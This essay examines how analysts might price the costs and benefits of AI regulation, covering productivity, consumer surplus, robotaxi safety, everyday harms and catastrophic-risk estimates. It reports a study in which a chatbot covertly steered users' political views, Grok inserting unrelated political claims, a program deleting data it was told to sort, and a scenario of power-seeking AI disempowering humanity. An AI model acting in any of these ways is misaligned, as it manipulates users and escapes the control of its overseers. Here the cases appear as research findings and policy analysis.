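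Official figures have not settled how much AI has raised productivity. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity has grown much faster in the information sector than in the economy as a whole since generative AI arrived. Imas thinks the national figures have begun to reflect AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, that the effect is still small and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. Both readings fit the data because statisticians cannot measure what productivity would have been without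 AI.

Imas gives several reasons why gains on tasks may not show up in national figures. Participants in experiments often get training and a task that suits the tool, while most workers get neither. Jobs also contain tasks that AI doesn't speed up. If a programmer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI halves that time, the programmer saves 15% of the week, and less if colleagues take longer to review the extra code. A study of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations that AI can affect found no change in earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and ruled out effects above 2%.

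These forecasts also cover all uses of AI, while a rule on hiring software affects one. To use them in an impact assessment, an analyst would have to know how much of the 0.66% or the 1.5% comes from that software, and how much of that share the rule would prevent.

### Asking people what they would accept to do without AI

Consumer surplus was one of the effects British officials could not estimate. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimate it for chatbots and similar tools in the United States. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a payment. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted at each amount, the researchers estimated how much compensation users would need. The average was $124.50 a month, which they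 multiplied by the number of users and by 12 months:

$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 = $172 billion a year

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the value of generative AI to its users at $183 billion in July 2026. The same method gave $116 billion in July 2025. The rise between March and July 2026 came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

A minority of users account for most of this value. Half of users would give up every AI tool for a month for about $11 or less. If everyone needed only about $11, the yearly total would be $16 billion. The average is the right basis for total surplus, but it depends on the highest answers, and the researchers counted no value above $500, an amount that 12% of people refused. If all of those people would also have refused $1,000, raising the limit to $1,000 would add as much as $60 to the monthly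 average and about $83 billion to the yearly total.

The question was also hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they would really lose access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this. They also leave out companies' profits and effects on others, such as lost expertise or faster science. Their method cannot detect whether some people use a service only because everyone else does and would rather no one had it.

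For an impact assessment, a bigger problem is that the survey asks about losing every AI tool at once, which few rules would cause. A person who loses one chatbot can switch to another, and the researchers found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The loss from a rule that removed a single product could therefore be a small fraction of the survey's average. The survey also asks how much money people would accept to give up AI tools, which suits products they already have. For a product that a rule keeps off the market, the usual measure is what people would pay to get it, which is typically lower. People also can't reliably price a product that nobody has invented yet.

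### What earlier regulation did to innovation

Researchers have studied the innovation lost to rules that are already in force. In a 1973 study, Sam Peltzman examined a 1962 American law that required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Using the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs, he estimated that there would have been about 41 new drugs a year without the law. The actual number was about 16. However, some of the missing drugs would have been useless, and later researchers pointed out that the number of new drugs had also fallen in other countries.

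In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store and halved the number of new ones. Their model of the app market suggests that the law would eventually reduce consumer surplus from apps by about a third. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so launching fewer apps also means fewer successful ones. Much else changed in the store during those years, which makes it hard to isolate the law's effect completely. The surplus estimate also leaves out what people gained in privacy.

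*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, examines French labour rules, many of which apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. Companies just below that size were less likely to produce patents, and when demand for their products rose, their patenting increased less than that of other companies. By fitting a model of the whole economy to these data, the economists estimated that the rules work like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduce total innovation by about 5%. Nearly all of the loss was in small improvements, and the rules had little effect on radical inventions.

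The results are hard to apply to an AI testing duty. The French rules raise the cost of employing people, whatever a company produces, and the drug law required long clinical trials. The GDPR affected millions of small developers, while many proposed testing duties would cover only a few very large ones. But the French study is a useful warning about thresholds. If a duty starts at a certain company size or amount of computing power, some developers may stay just below it.

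### Benefits that arrive late and benefits that never arrive

Studies like Peltzman's count missing products, but a rule may only delay a product. Suppose a medical AI tool would be worth $100 million a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 3%, those benefits have a present value of $853 million, which is the loss if a rule bans the tool permanently.

Now suppose the rule delays the tool by two years. If patients still get ten years of use from it, every yearly benefit moves back by two years, and the loss is:

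$853 million − $853 million / 1.03² = $49 million

But medical tools become obsolete. If a better tool will replace this one on the same date with or without the rule, the first two years of benefit are never recovered, and the loss is $191 million. An analyst who treats the delay as a ban overstates the cost at least fourfold, while one who assumes that every benefit arrives later may understate it by about the same factor.

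When the discount rate rises from 3% to 7%, the loss from the ban falls to $702 million, but the loss from moving all ten years back rises from $49 million to $89 million. A higher rate lowers the present value of future benefits, but it also increases the share of that value lost when the benefits are delayed.

The difference between a delayed benefit and a lost one is clearest in health. In the Swedish trial, AI-supported screening found about 1,400 more cancers per million women. If a country introduced it a year late, some of those women would be diagnosed at a later scan with little harm, and others would be diagnosed too late for treatment to work as well. In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues studied an American law that charged drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews. They estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that regulators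 later withdrew as unsafe took away at most 56,000. An assessment of an AI rule would also need to estimate both gains and losses, but the drug study could do so because it looked at drugs that had already reached patients.

### Waymo: a benefit that analysts can count

Robotaxis come closer to this standard than most AI products, because an injury means the same thing whether a person or a computer is driving. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance. Waymo adjusted the human figure for crashes that drivers don't report to the police.

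Independent researchers have found a similar advantage. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate for all crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other robotaxi companies because they don't publish their mileage.

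On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three had entered a closed construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The ban lasts until the company shows it has fixed the problem.

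To estimate the injuries such a ban might cause, an analyst needs to know what passengers do instead. Some will go by human-driven car. Others will stay with Waymo and take city streets, as they did during an earlier freeway restriction in 2026, when eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* warned of longer rides. Suppose a ban affects 10 million miles of travel, of which 6 million move to human drivers on freeways and 4 million to Waymo cars on city streets. If the distances stay the same, then:

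Extra injury crashes = 6 × (human freeway rate − Waymo freeway rate) + 4 × (Waymo street rate − Waymo freeway rate)

Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles on streets. If human drivers have 1 per million miles on freeways, the answer depends on Waymo's own freeway rate.

| Assumed Waymo freeway rate | Effect of the ban on injury crashes |
|---|---|
| 0.18 (82% below human drivers) | 6.9 more |
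| 0.52 (48% below human drivers) | 3.5 more |
| 1.20 (20% above human drivers) | 3.3 fewer |

Waymo's average does not show which row is right. Its human benchmark excludes freeways, and the company says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Much of its advantage comes from situations that are rare on freeways: intersections, pedestrians and cyclists account for 531 of the 841 crashes. For rear-end crashes, which can happen on any road, the reduction was only 48%. Freeways also have their own dangers, including work crews close to fast traffic. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says the software changes constantly, so past results may not apply to the cars now on the road.

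The estimate also depends on what Waymo would have done without the ban. After California imposed it, Waymo paused its freeway rides in other states too, without being ordered to. If it would have paused them in California anyway, some of the lost rides, and any injuries that follow, were not caused by the ban. A fair estimate would also count the crashes that the ban prevents in construction zones. No such crash had happened by November, but a single crash into a work crew could injure several people.

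### A testing duty compared with a ban

Most AI safety proposals would delay some models or add paperwork without banning the technology. Productivity forecasts give a rough idea of what a delay costs. Suppose a rule delays all AI progress by one month in an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, about the size of the American one. If AI adds 0.66% to output over ten years at an even pace, as in Acemoglu's estimate, the delay costs about $1.7 billion a year. With Penn Wharton's 1.5%, it costs about $3.8 billion a year. If AI raised growth by a full percentage point every year, the delay would cost $25 billion a year.

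The consumer survey gives a similar figure. The average value per user rose by $26.50 in the eight months to March 2026, or about $3.30 a month. If better models caused the whole rise, being one month behind would cost 115 million users about $4.6 billion a year. Losing the tools entirely would cost them $172 billion, about 37 times as much. But the value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the same method applied to those months would show no cost.

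A testing duty on a few developers would probably cost much less than delaying all AI by a month. Users would still have older models and competitors' models, and a developer that tests during training might not release any later. A duty to report incidents after release would delay very little, so most of its cost would be staff time. But delays can add up, because developers use each generation of models to build the next. If each generation takes a month longer, a country with one generation a year would be ten months behind after a decade. The loss from a delay would also be far larger if AI brings very large gains, such as much longer lives.

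The view that governments undercount these costs rests partly on an argument about incentives. Kingman and Vadera (2026), a former Treasury official and a former minister, point out in *Taming Leviathan*, their paper on British regulation, that the costs of a rule fall on businesses, consumers and public services, not on the department that writes it. They add that the British government has a target for cutting the cost of paperwork but doesn't measure the larger cost of what rules require companies to do. They also worry about the combined cost of many rules, which an assessment of a single rule can easily miss. The British and Californian assessments, which priced staff time but not users' losses, support part of this argument.

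Supporters of testing reply that critics assume a loss of innovation without showing one. Wilson argues that companies competing for market share won't slow down over such a small expense, and that tests could speed up adoption by making businesses trust AI more. Her comparison with training costs is a good answer to the claim that tests are too expensive, but it doesn't address delay. A $235,000 test that held up a widely used model for a month could cost users far more than the test. Neither side has measured how long a legal testing requirement delays AI models or how much it increases trust.

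Kingman and Vadera also give an example of regulation that increased innovation. Britain required its largest banks to let customers share their account data securely with other companies, and new payment and lending services used the data to enter the market. These services had about 17 million users in April 2026. An analyst who assumed that the rule could only hold back innovation would have counted its effect on innovation as a harm instead of a benefit.

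## Why everyday and slow-building harms are hard to count

Few of the harms that a rule prevents have a price either. Rare catastrophes raise special problems of probability. But ordinary harms such as scams, unfair refusals and bad information are hard to value too, because the analyst needs four numbers:

Yearly benefit = cases per year × AI's share of them × fraction of those the rule prevents × loss per case

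The British illustration on workplace discrimination took roughly this form, using guesses for AI's share and the rule's effect. The missing numbers vary from harm to harm.

### Fraud, discrimination and privacy

Fraud comes closest to a usable figure, because the losses are already in money and the police collect reports of them. It is harder to estimate how much fraud would not have happened without AI. Counting every scam in which a criminal used AI would overstate the amount, because some of those criminals would have sent the same message without it. Someone who wired money after a phone call from a supposed grandson often can't tell whether software produced the voice, and nobody can observe what the caller would have done without the software.

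Suppose 20,000 people in one state lose an average of $5,000 a year to phone impersonators, a total of $100 million. If AI accounts for 10% of the loss and a rule on voice cloning prevents a fifth of AI's share, the rule saves $2 million a year. If AI accounts for 30% and the rule prevents half of that share, it saves $15 million. Both estimates are consistent with the same crime statistics. Estimates for security breaches have a similar gap, and the evidence on prevention is also weak, as it was in California's estimate.

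Cases of discrimination are hard to count without an agreed definition. Kaminski (2023) points out in the law review article *Regulating the Risks of AI* that lawyers disagree about what discrimination is. Some think the law should treat everyone the same, while others think equal treatment can itself be unfair to a disadvantaged group. Suppose hiring software applies one cutoff to everybody, and 300 of 1,000 men pass but only 200 of 1,000 women. There may be no discrimination on the narrower view and up to 100 cases on the broader one, and better data won't settle which count is right.

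AI's share of discrimination could even be negative. If human recruiters would have turned away 50 applicants because of their ethnicity and the software turns away 30 for the same reason, the software causes 30 cases but prevents 50. A rule that sends employers back to human screening would add 20 cases.

For privacy harms, analysts usually lack a figure for the loss per case. Kaminski notes that identity theft is easy to observe and measure, but that harms to dignity or autonomy and exposure to possible future theft are not. If hackers copy a million people's medical records and 2,000 of those people suffer identity theft within a year, an analyst can add up what the 2,000 lost. The other 998,000 have lost something too, since strangers may know about their illnesses, but no bill or police report records it.

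| | Cases per year | AI's share | Effect of the rule | Loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraud and security breaches** | Reported in part | Mostly unknown | Weak evidence | Known in money |
| **Discrimination** | Disputed, because definitions differ | Unknown, possibly negative | Unknown | Tribunal awards are a partial guide |
| **Loss of privacy** | Known for thefts, not for hidden uses of data | Unknown | Unknown | Known for identity theft, not for dignity or autonomy |
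| **Epistemic erosion** | No agreed unit to count | Some experiments on opinions and knowledge | Unknown | No figure |

### What researchers have measured about epistemic erosion

Epistemic erosion, the slow damage to what people know and trust, has no natural unit of measurement. Researchers have measured parts of it, mainly what people learn from AI and how much AI can change their opinions.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain. Those who discussed political issues with an AI came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, improving as much as people who searched the internet. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began putting the claims it was checking to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing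 its own verdicts. The chatbots made multiple errors, especially about breaking news, and some accepted AI-generated political banners as real. These errors are compatible with the trial results because Full Fact chose claims that were already suspect and often new. Its test is therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots mislead people on ordinary questions.

Research on persuasion has found larger effects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and humans argue for British policy positions in text chats. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the strongest human group, 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Measured against a neutral conversation, AI also raised more than three times as much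 for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Changing someone's mind is not in itself a harm, since the person may have learned something. It is more worrying for epistemic erosion that inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and that participants were largely unable to tell which they had heard. But most of the effect was temporary. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

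Participants in persuasion studies agree to discuss politics with a persuader. Ordinary users mostly ask about other things, and the fear is that a company could influence them without their noticing. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated topics, where they were so out of place that people noticed.

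Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler version. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third had an ordinary chatbot and one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

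Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. On a broader index of three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively. Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. In the covert group, 40% of people never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings for it. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

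Timing explains some of the gap between 1 and 21, but it probably isn't the main reason. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect minutes after it ended, and the British follow-up suggests that much of such an effect fades within months. But even among participants who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, covert persuasion had less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

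### From individual opinions to a society's loss

An analyst might be tempted to multiply the 1-point effect by the number of chatbot users and look for a price per changed opinion. The total would mean very little, because opinions cause public harm mainly through collective decisions. Take an election between two candidates in which 40% of voters use the same chatbot, and the chatbot covertly moves 1% of them from one side to the other. The result shifts by 0.4 points:

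40% × 1% = 0.4%

The same effect on individual voters can decide an election or leave the outcome unchanged. If AI persuasion shifts 0.4% of the vote from one candidate to the other, a result of 50.3% to 49.7% becomes 49.9% to 50.1% and the winner changes, but a candidate who was ahead 52% to 48% still wins. Two rival campaigns with equally good AI may also largely cancel each other out, while a company that steers all its users the same way meets no such resistance. Hackenburg and colleagues note that developers could tilt a contest this way by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

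Even if a chatbot did reverse an election, the analyst would still need to put a monetary value on the harm. Half the voters may prefer the new winner, but most people would object to the manipulation itself, and there is no market price or court award to base its value on.

Experiments also miss any harm that falls on everyone at once. Velez and colleagues compared people who had a persuasive chatbot with people who did not, but both groups lived in the same country and could read the same news. If AI makes the news worse for everybody, both groups are harmed equally, and comparing them does not reveal the harm.

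*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge? (2026)*, a research summary from MIT's Stone Center, describes how AI could erode shared knowledge. People who work something out for themselves add to the general knowledge that others draw on. AI that gives them the answer weakens their reason to learn, so each person may gain from the convenience while shared knowledge shrinks. In the worst case, useful general knowledge gradually disappears, although larger and better-connected communities are less at risk. This is a theory rather than a measurement, and no experiment on individuals could confirm it or rule it out.

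The small effect in the American experiment is still evidence against the view that chatbots are already swaying elections by stealth, because a system built for that purpose moved few people. Real conditions may be less favourable to covert persuasion than the experiment was, since the researchers chose a topic on which few people have firm views and paid participants to use the chatbot. Political conversations are also rare in ordinary use. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude were about elections or voting.

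The danger may also be greater than the experiment suggests. The researchers told the chatbot to be discreet, and they changed only its instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. They estimated an effect of 1 point, with a margin of error from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended one, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to decide many close elections. Users in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. That may deter companies from covert persuasion, but it is also a small loss of trust that a measure of opinions would miss.

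### Asking people what a harm is worth

Economists have a standard method for valuing things that nobody buys or sells. They describe a change to a sample of people, ask what each person would pay for it, and scale up the average answer. Environmental economists have long used such surveys to value wildlife and wilderness. In principle, economists could also ask people what they would pay for a rule against covert persuasion by chatbots.

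Surveys that ask people what they would pay for a benefit have two well-known faults. First, people tend to promise more than they would actually pay. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues reviewed studies that compared the two amounts and found that the hypothetical one was typically about 35% higher, and in some studies several times higher. Second, people barely adjust their answers to the size of the benefit, which economists call insensitivity to scope. In a 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average they offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Respondents were apparently expressing concern about the birds rather than valuing a particular number of them.

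Later surveys with more careful designs have often found that people offer to pay more for larger benefits, though seldom in proportion. This weak response to size could ruin estimates for AI harms. Most rules would reduce a risk rather than end it, so the analyst needs to know what a 10% cut is worth compared with a 50% cut. If people offer about the same for both, a weak rule will look as valuable as a strong one.

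Researchers can deal with the first fault by giving people's answers real consequences. Some ask people to state the most they would pay for a product and then draw a cash amount at random. Anyone who stated more than that amount gets the product, and everyone else gets the cash, so people do best by answering honestly. But researchers can only do this with something they can hand over, such as a subscription, and not with a benefit like better-informed voters.

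Covert persuasion creates a further difficulty because people can't price a harm they don't know about. Someone whose views a chatbot has changed may be happy with the new ones. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics (2026)* argues more generally that if an AI system can alter what people want, their using or buying it does not show that it makes them better off. The paper recommends using independent measures of well-being and checking whether people still endorse their preferences after reflecting on them.

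### Products that people use but wish did not exist

Asking people only about their own use of a familiar product can mislead, even when they answer honestly. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. Their method has since become a useful test of consumer-surplus figures like those for AI tools.

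The economists began with the usual question of how much money a student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They then asked how much the student would need if the other participating students at the same university were deactivating too. Finally, they asked whether students would pay, or want to be paid, to have all participants deactivated, including themselves.

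| Average per user, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when other participants leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone, including themselves, to leave | $24 | $6 |

TikTok is worth $55 to its average user on the usual measure but minus $24 on the last one, because 60% of users would pay to have it switched off for the whole group. The $79 difference reflects how much worse students expect to feel as non-users among users than on a campus without TikTok. Students most often explained this by a fear of missing out. When the economists included students who didn't use TikTok, the average amount people would pay to switch it off rose to $43, according to their later summary for the Brookings Institution, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

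The students may not be typical. Only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who started the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and people who dislike social media may have been more willing to join. But the method doesn't produce negative values for everything. When the economists repeated it with map and navigation apps, the value fell but stayed large and positive.

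Some AI use follows the same pattern. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked 993 American parents what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for a teenage child. Offers rose by more than 60% when the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. Some of the parents also read about a field experiment in which students who had used AI freely later scored nearly 20% lower on a test without it. This made them much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills, and 57% of them said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the others. Yet they offered about as much as the others for their own child's subscription. Parents seem to be paying partly to keep their child from falling behind.

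Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the value of chatbots and similar tools at $172 billion a year by asking each person only about losing their own access. That figure fits a rule that would take AI away from a few people while others kept it. For a rule that applies to everyone, such as a ban on AI in school exams, it may overstate the cost, and for some groups the supposed cost may even be a benefit.

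The correction may not be large for AI in general. An adult who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday or fix a spreadsheet probably doesn't care much whether the neighbours have one, so in this respect the tool may be more like a map than like TikTok. Competition matters more in schools and some workplaces. Neither study measures what adults would pay for nobody to have chatbots, so the size of the correction is unknown.

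### Whether a harm without a number stays that way

Kaminski thinks missing data is only part of the problem. Many AI laws follow a model she calls risk regulation, in which companies or officials assess the risks of a technology and reduce them so that people can use it. Formal risk analysis multiplies the probability of an event by the loss it causes, and she argues that harms that don't fit this formula tend to be overlooked. She cites the legal scholar Daniel Farber, who criticised American nuclear regulators for refusing to consider terrorist attacks because they could not quantify the risk.

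She also warns that numbers can hide political choices. An engineer who picks a threshold for "fair" hiring software takes a side in the dispute over what discrimination is, but the choice looks technical, and the public has little chance to contest it. Averages can conceal who is harmed, as when a system works well for most people and badly for a small minority. Because risk regulation usually starts by assuming that people will use the technology, regulators may never ask whether to allow a particular use at all.

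Part of Kaminski's argument applies to the British assessment, which put a price on guessed compliance costs but not on the harm prevented. But she acknowledges that some risk regulation is qualitative, and a regulator who gives up on measurement still has to choose between rules. It would be hard to tell whether that choice was any less arbitrary than one based on measurement.

The law professor Richard Revesz is more optimistic. His paper *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits* (2014) argues that "unquantifiable" benefits are ones that nobody has quantified yet. His examples are the value of a statistical life and the social cost of carbon (the damage done by one extra ton of carbon dioxide), which analysts once considered unquantifiable and now use routinely. He credits government funding with much of this progress, and he worried that proposed cuts to social science research would slow further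 progress.

Revesz's examples suggest which AI harms will be easiest to price. Deaths are easy to count, and economists used wages in dangerous jobs to value them. Carbon dioxide is easy to measure, and scientists had models linking emissions to temperature and damage. Fraud cases can also be counted, and the losses are already in money, so better records could fill much of the gap. Researchers could study how often biased refusals occur once officials choose a definition. Epistemic erosion has no unit of measurement, and no model links one misleading answer to a poorer society. Revesz may still turn out to be right about it, but an analyst writing an assessment next year can't wait to find out.

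People can still disagree about a harm after someone has put a number on it. The official American estimate of the social cost of carbon was about $51 a ton in 2021, and the Environmental Protection Agency put it at about $190 in 2023. Much of the difference came from a lower discount rate, which is partly a judgement about how much future people matter. Kaminski's point about hidden choices therefore still holds despite Revesz's reply, though people can at least see a published discount rate and object to it.

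### Proposals to measure AI harms

Proposals in 2026 have focused on collecting better evidence. In November, as Congress debated whether to slow AI development, Esmer and Ozel (2026) called for a standardised, independently verified system to track AI's harms in their paper *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*. Standard definitions would let analysts compare figures between companies and years, and verification would matter because companies have a reason to underreport harms.

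Such a system could count cases and, if each record explained how AI was involved, perhaps give a rough estimate of AI's share. Estimating how many cases a rule prevents would still require comparing places or periods with and without the rule. The system would also work much better for fraud than for epistemic erosion, because a slow decline in what people know or trust may never produce an incident to report.

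Velez and colleagues suggest measurements that suit slow harms better. They want persuasion studies to record how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use, as well as how much it changes their minds. They also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could regularly ask it the same questions and look for a political shift in the answers. These audits would detect an attempt at manipulation but would not measure how much harm it did.

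## Putting numbers on catastrophic risk

Fraud and biased refusals happen often enough to count. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that some safety rules aim to prevent, so analysts have no past cases to count. Analysts usually measure a rare danger by its expected loss, which is the probability of the event multiplied by the size of the loss. If a dam has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and a failure would cost $500 million, the expected loss is $5 million a year. A rule that halves that chance has a benefit of $2.5 million a year.

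Engineers can estimate the 1% from the records of other dams. The risks in some industries are understood well enough for regulators to set limits on them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. American aviation regulators want less than a one in a billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year.

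Koessler and colleagues describe estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable. They want companies to use these estimates to inform decisions but not to settle them, partly because a fixed limit would give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that the risk is low, because developers keep replacing their systems, and a new model may be able to do dangerous things that the last one could not.

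### Where the probabilities come from

Analysts who want a probability anyway have to take it from surveys, from forecasters, or from models that break a catastrophe into steps.

In the survey that economists and lawyers cite most, Katja Grace and colleagues asked more than 2,500 AI researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) reports that the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and that the means were above 10%. *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein 2024) uses 19%, the mean answer to a question about losing control of advanced AI. Estimates taken from this one survey therefore range from 5% to 19%, depending on the question and on whether the median or the mean is used.

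People with good forecasting records give much lower numbers. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median "superforecaster", someone who had done very well on earlier questions about world events, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert in the same tournament said 3%. The institute later brought together a group of sceptics and a group of worried experts to debate the question over several weeks. The sceptics finished at 0.12% and the worried experts at 20%, close to where they had begun. A good record doesn't settle who is right, because forecasters earn it on questions that resolve within a year or two. Each year without an extinction is almost equally compatible with both groups' estimates.

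The step-by-step method multiplies the chances of the events that would have to happen on the way to a catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a well-known example in 2021, covering the period to 2070. His six steps were that people can build AI able to plan and act strategically, that they have strong reasons to, that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, that some of these systems seek power and do great damage, that they end up disempowering humanity, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe:

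65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

Each figure after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Small disagreements compound, so a reader who lowers all six figures by a fifth gets an overall estimate of 1.3%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that all such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that the separate steps toward it do have precedents. Software already beats people at chess and Go, a program told to sort data quickly has deleted the data instead, and invasive animals have wiped out native ones. These cases are relevant, but they don't establish a probability. The history of invasive species shows that a more capable species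 can eliminate a weaker one, but not whether the chance of AI doing the same to humans is 0.1% or 40%.

The table shows what these figures imply if an analyst values the lives of about 340 million Americans at $10 million each, or $3.4 quadrillion in total. Jones uses $10 million as a round number for the value of a statistical life.

| Source of the probability | Probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
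| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | $13 trillion |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 3% | $102 trillion |
| Carlsmith's six steps, 2021 | 5% | $170 trillion |
| Surveyed AI researchers, median | 5% to 10% | $170 trillion to $340 trillion |
| Surveyed AI researchers, mean for loss of control | 19% | $646 trillion |

The highest expected loss is 50 times the lowest. The rows do not cover exactly the same event. Carlsmith and the survey include outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future, so multiplying their probability estimates by the value of every life overstates the deaths. Newer statements have not narrowed the range. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, while Jones was using 1% as a cautious starting point.

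Even the lowest figure in the table is more than a third of a year's American output, so the risk is not negligible even according to the most sceptical source. But a rule's benefit is only the part of the expected loss that it prevents. If it removes a hundredth of the risk, its benefit is $130 billion on the superforecasters' figure and about $6.5 trillion on the highest. Surveys and tournaments collect estimates of how likely the disaster is, but hardly ever of how much a particular testing duty would lower that chance.

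### What 1% is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has made the best-known attempt to get from a probability to a budget. His first step is the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth:

$10 million × 1% = $100,000 per person

American output per person is about $85,000 a year, so the sum of $100,000 is more than a year's income. But people would be protecting the rest of their lives, perhaps 40 years, and could spread the payments. Paying over 20 years would cost each person $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output per person. Paying over ten years would cost about 12%.

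This step extrapolates beyond the evidence, which comes from tiny risks like Sunstein's 1 in 100,000. Someone who will pay $90 to avoid such a risk may be unable to pay $90,000 to avoid one a thousand times larger. Jones also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. He does not claim this was the right amount, so the comparison shows only that societies sometimes accept losses of this size.

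His model then adds three considerations. The first is how soon the danger arrives. If it comes in ten years, an average 40-year-old will have 30 years left to lose instead of 40, and with a little discounting those years are worth about 120 times the person's annual consumption. Removing the whole 1% risk is therefore worth 1.2 years of output, because the model treats output and consumption as the same thing. The second is how much of the risk money can remove, which Jones sets at half. The third is how effective the spending is, and he assumes that spending a whole year of national output would eliminate half of the removable part.

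He then looks for the yearly spending, as a share of output, that makes people best off over the period.

| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
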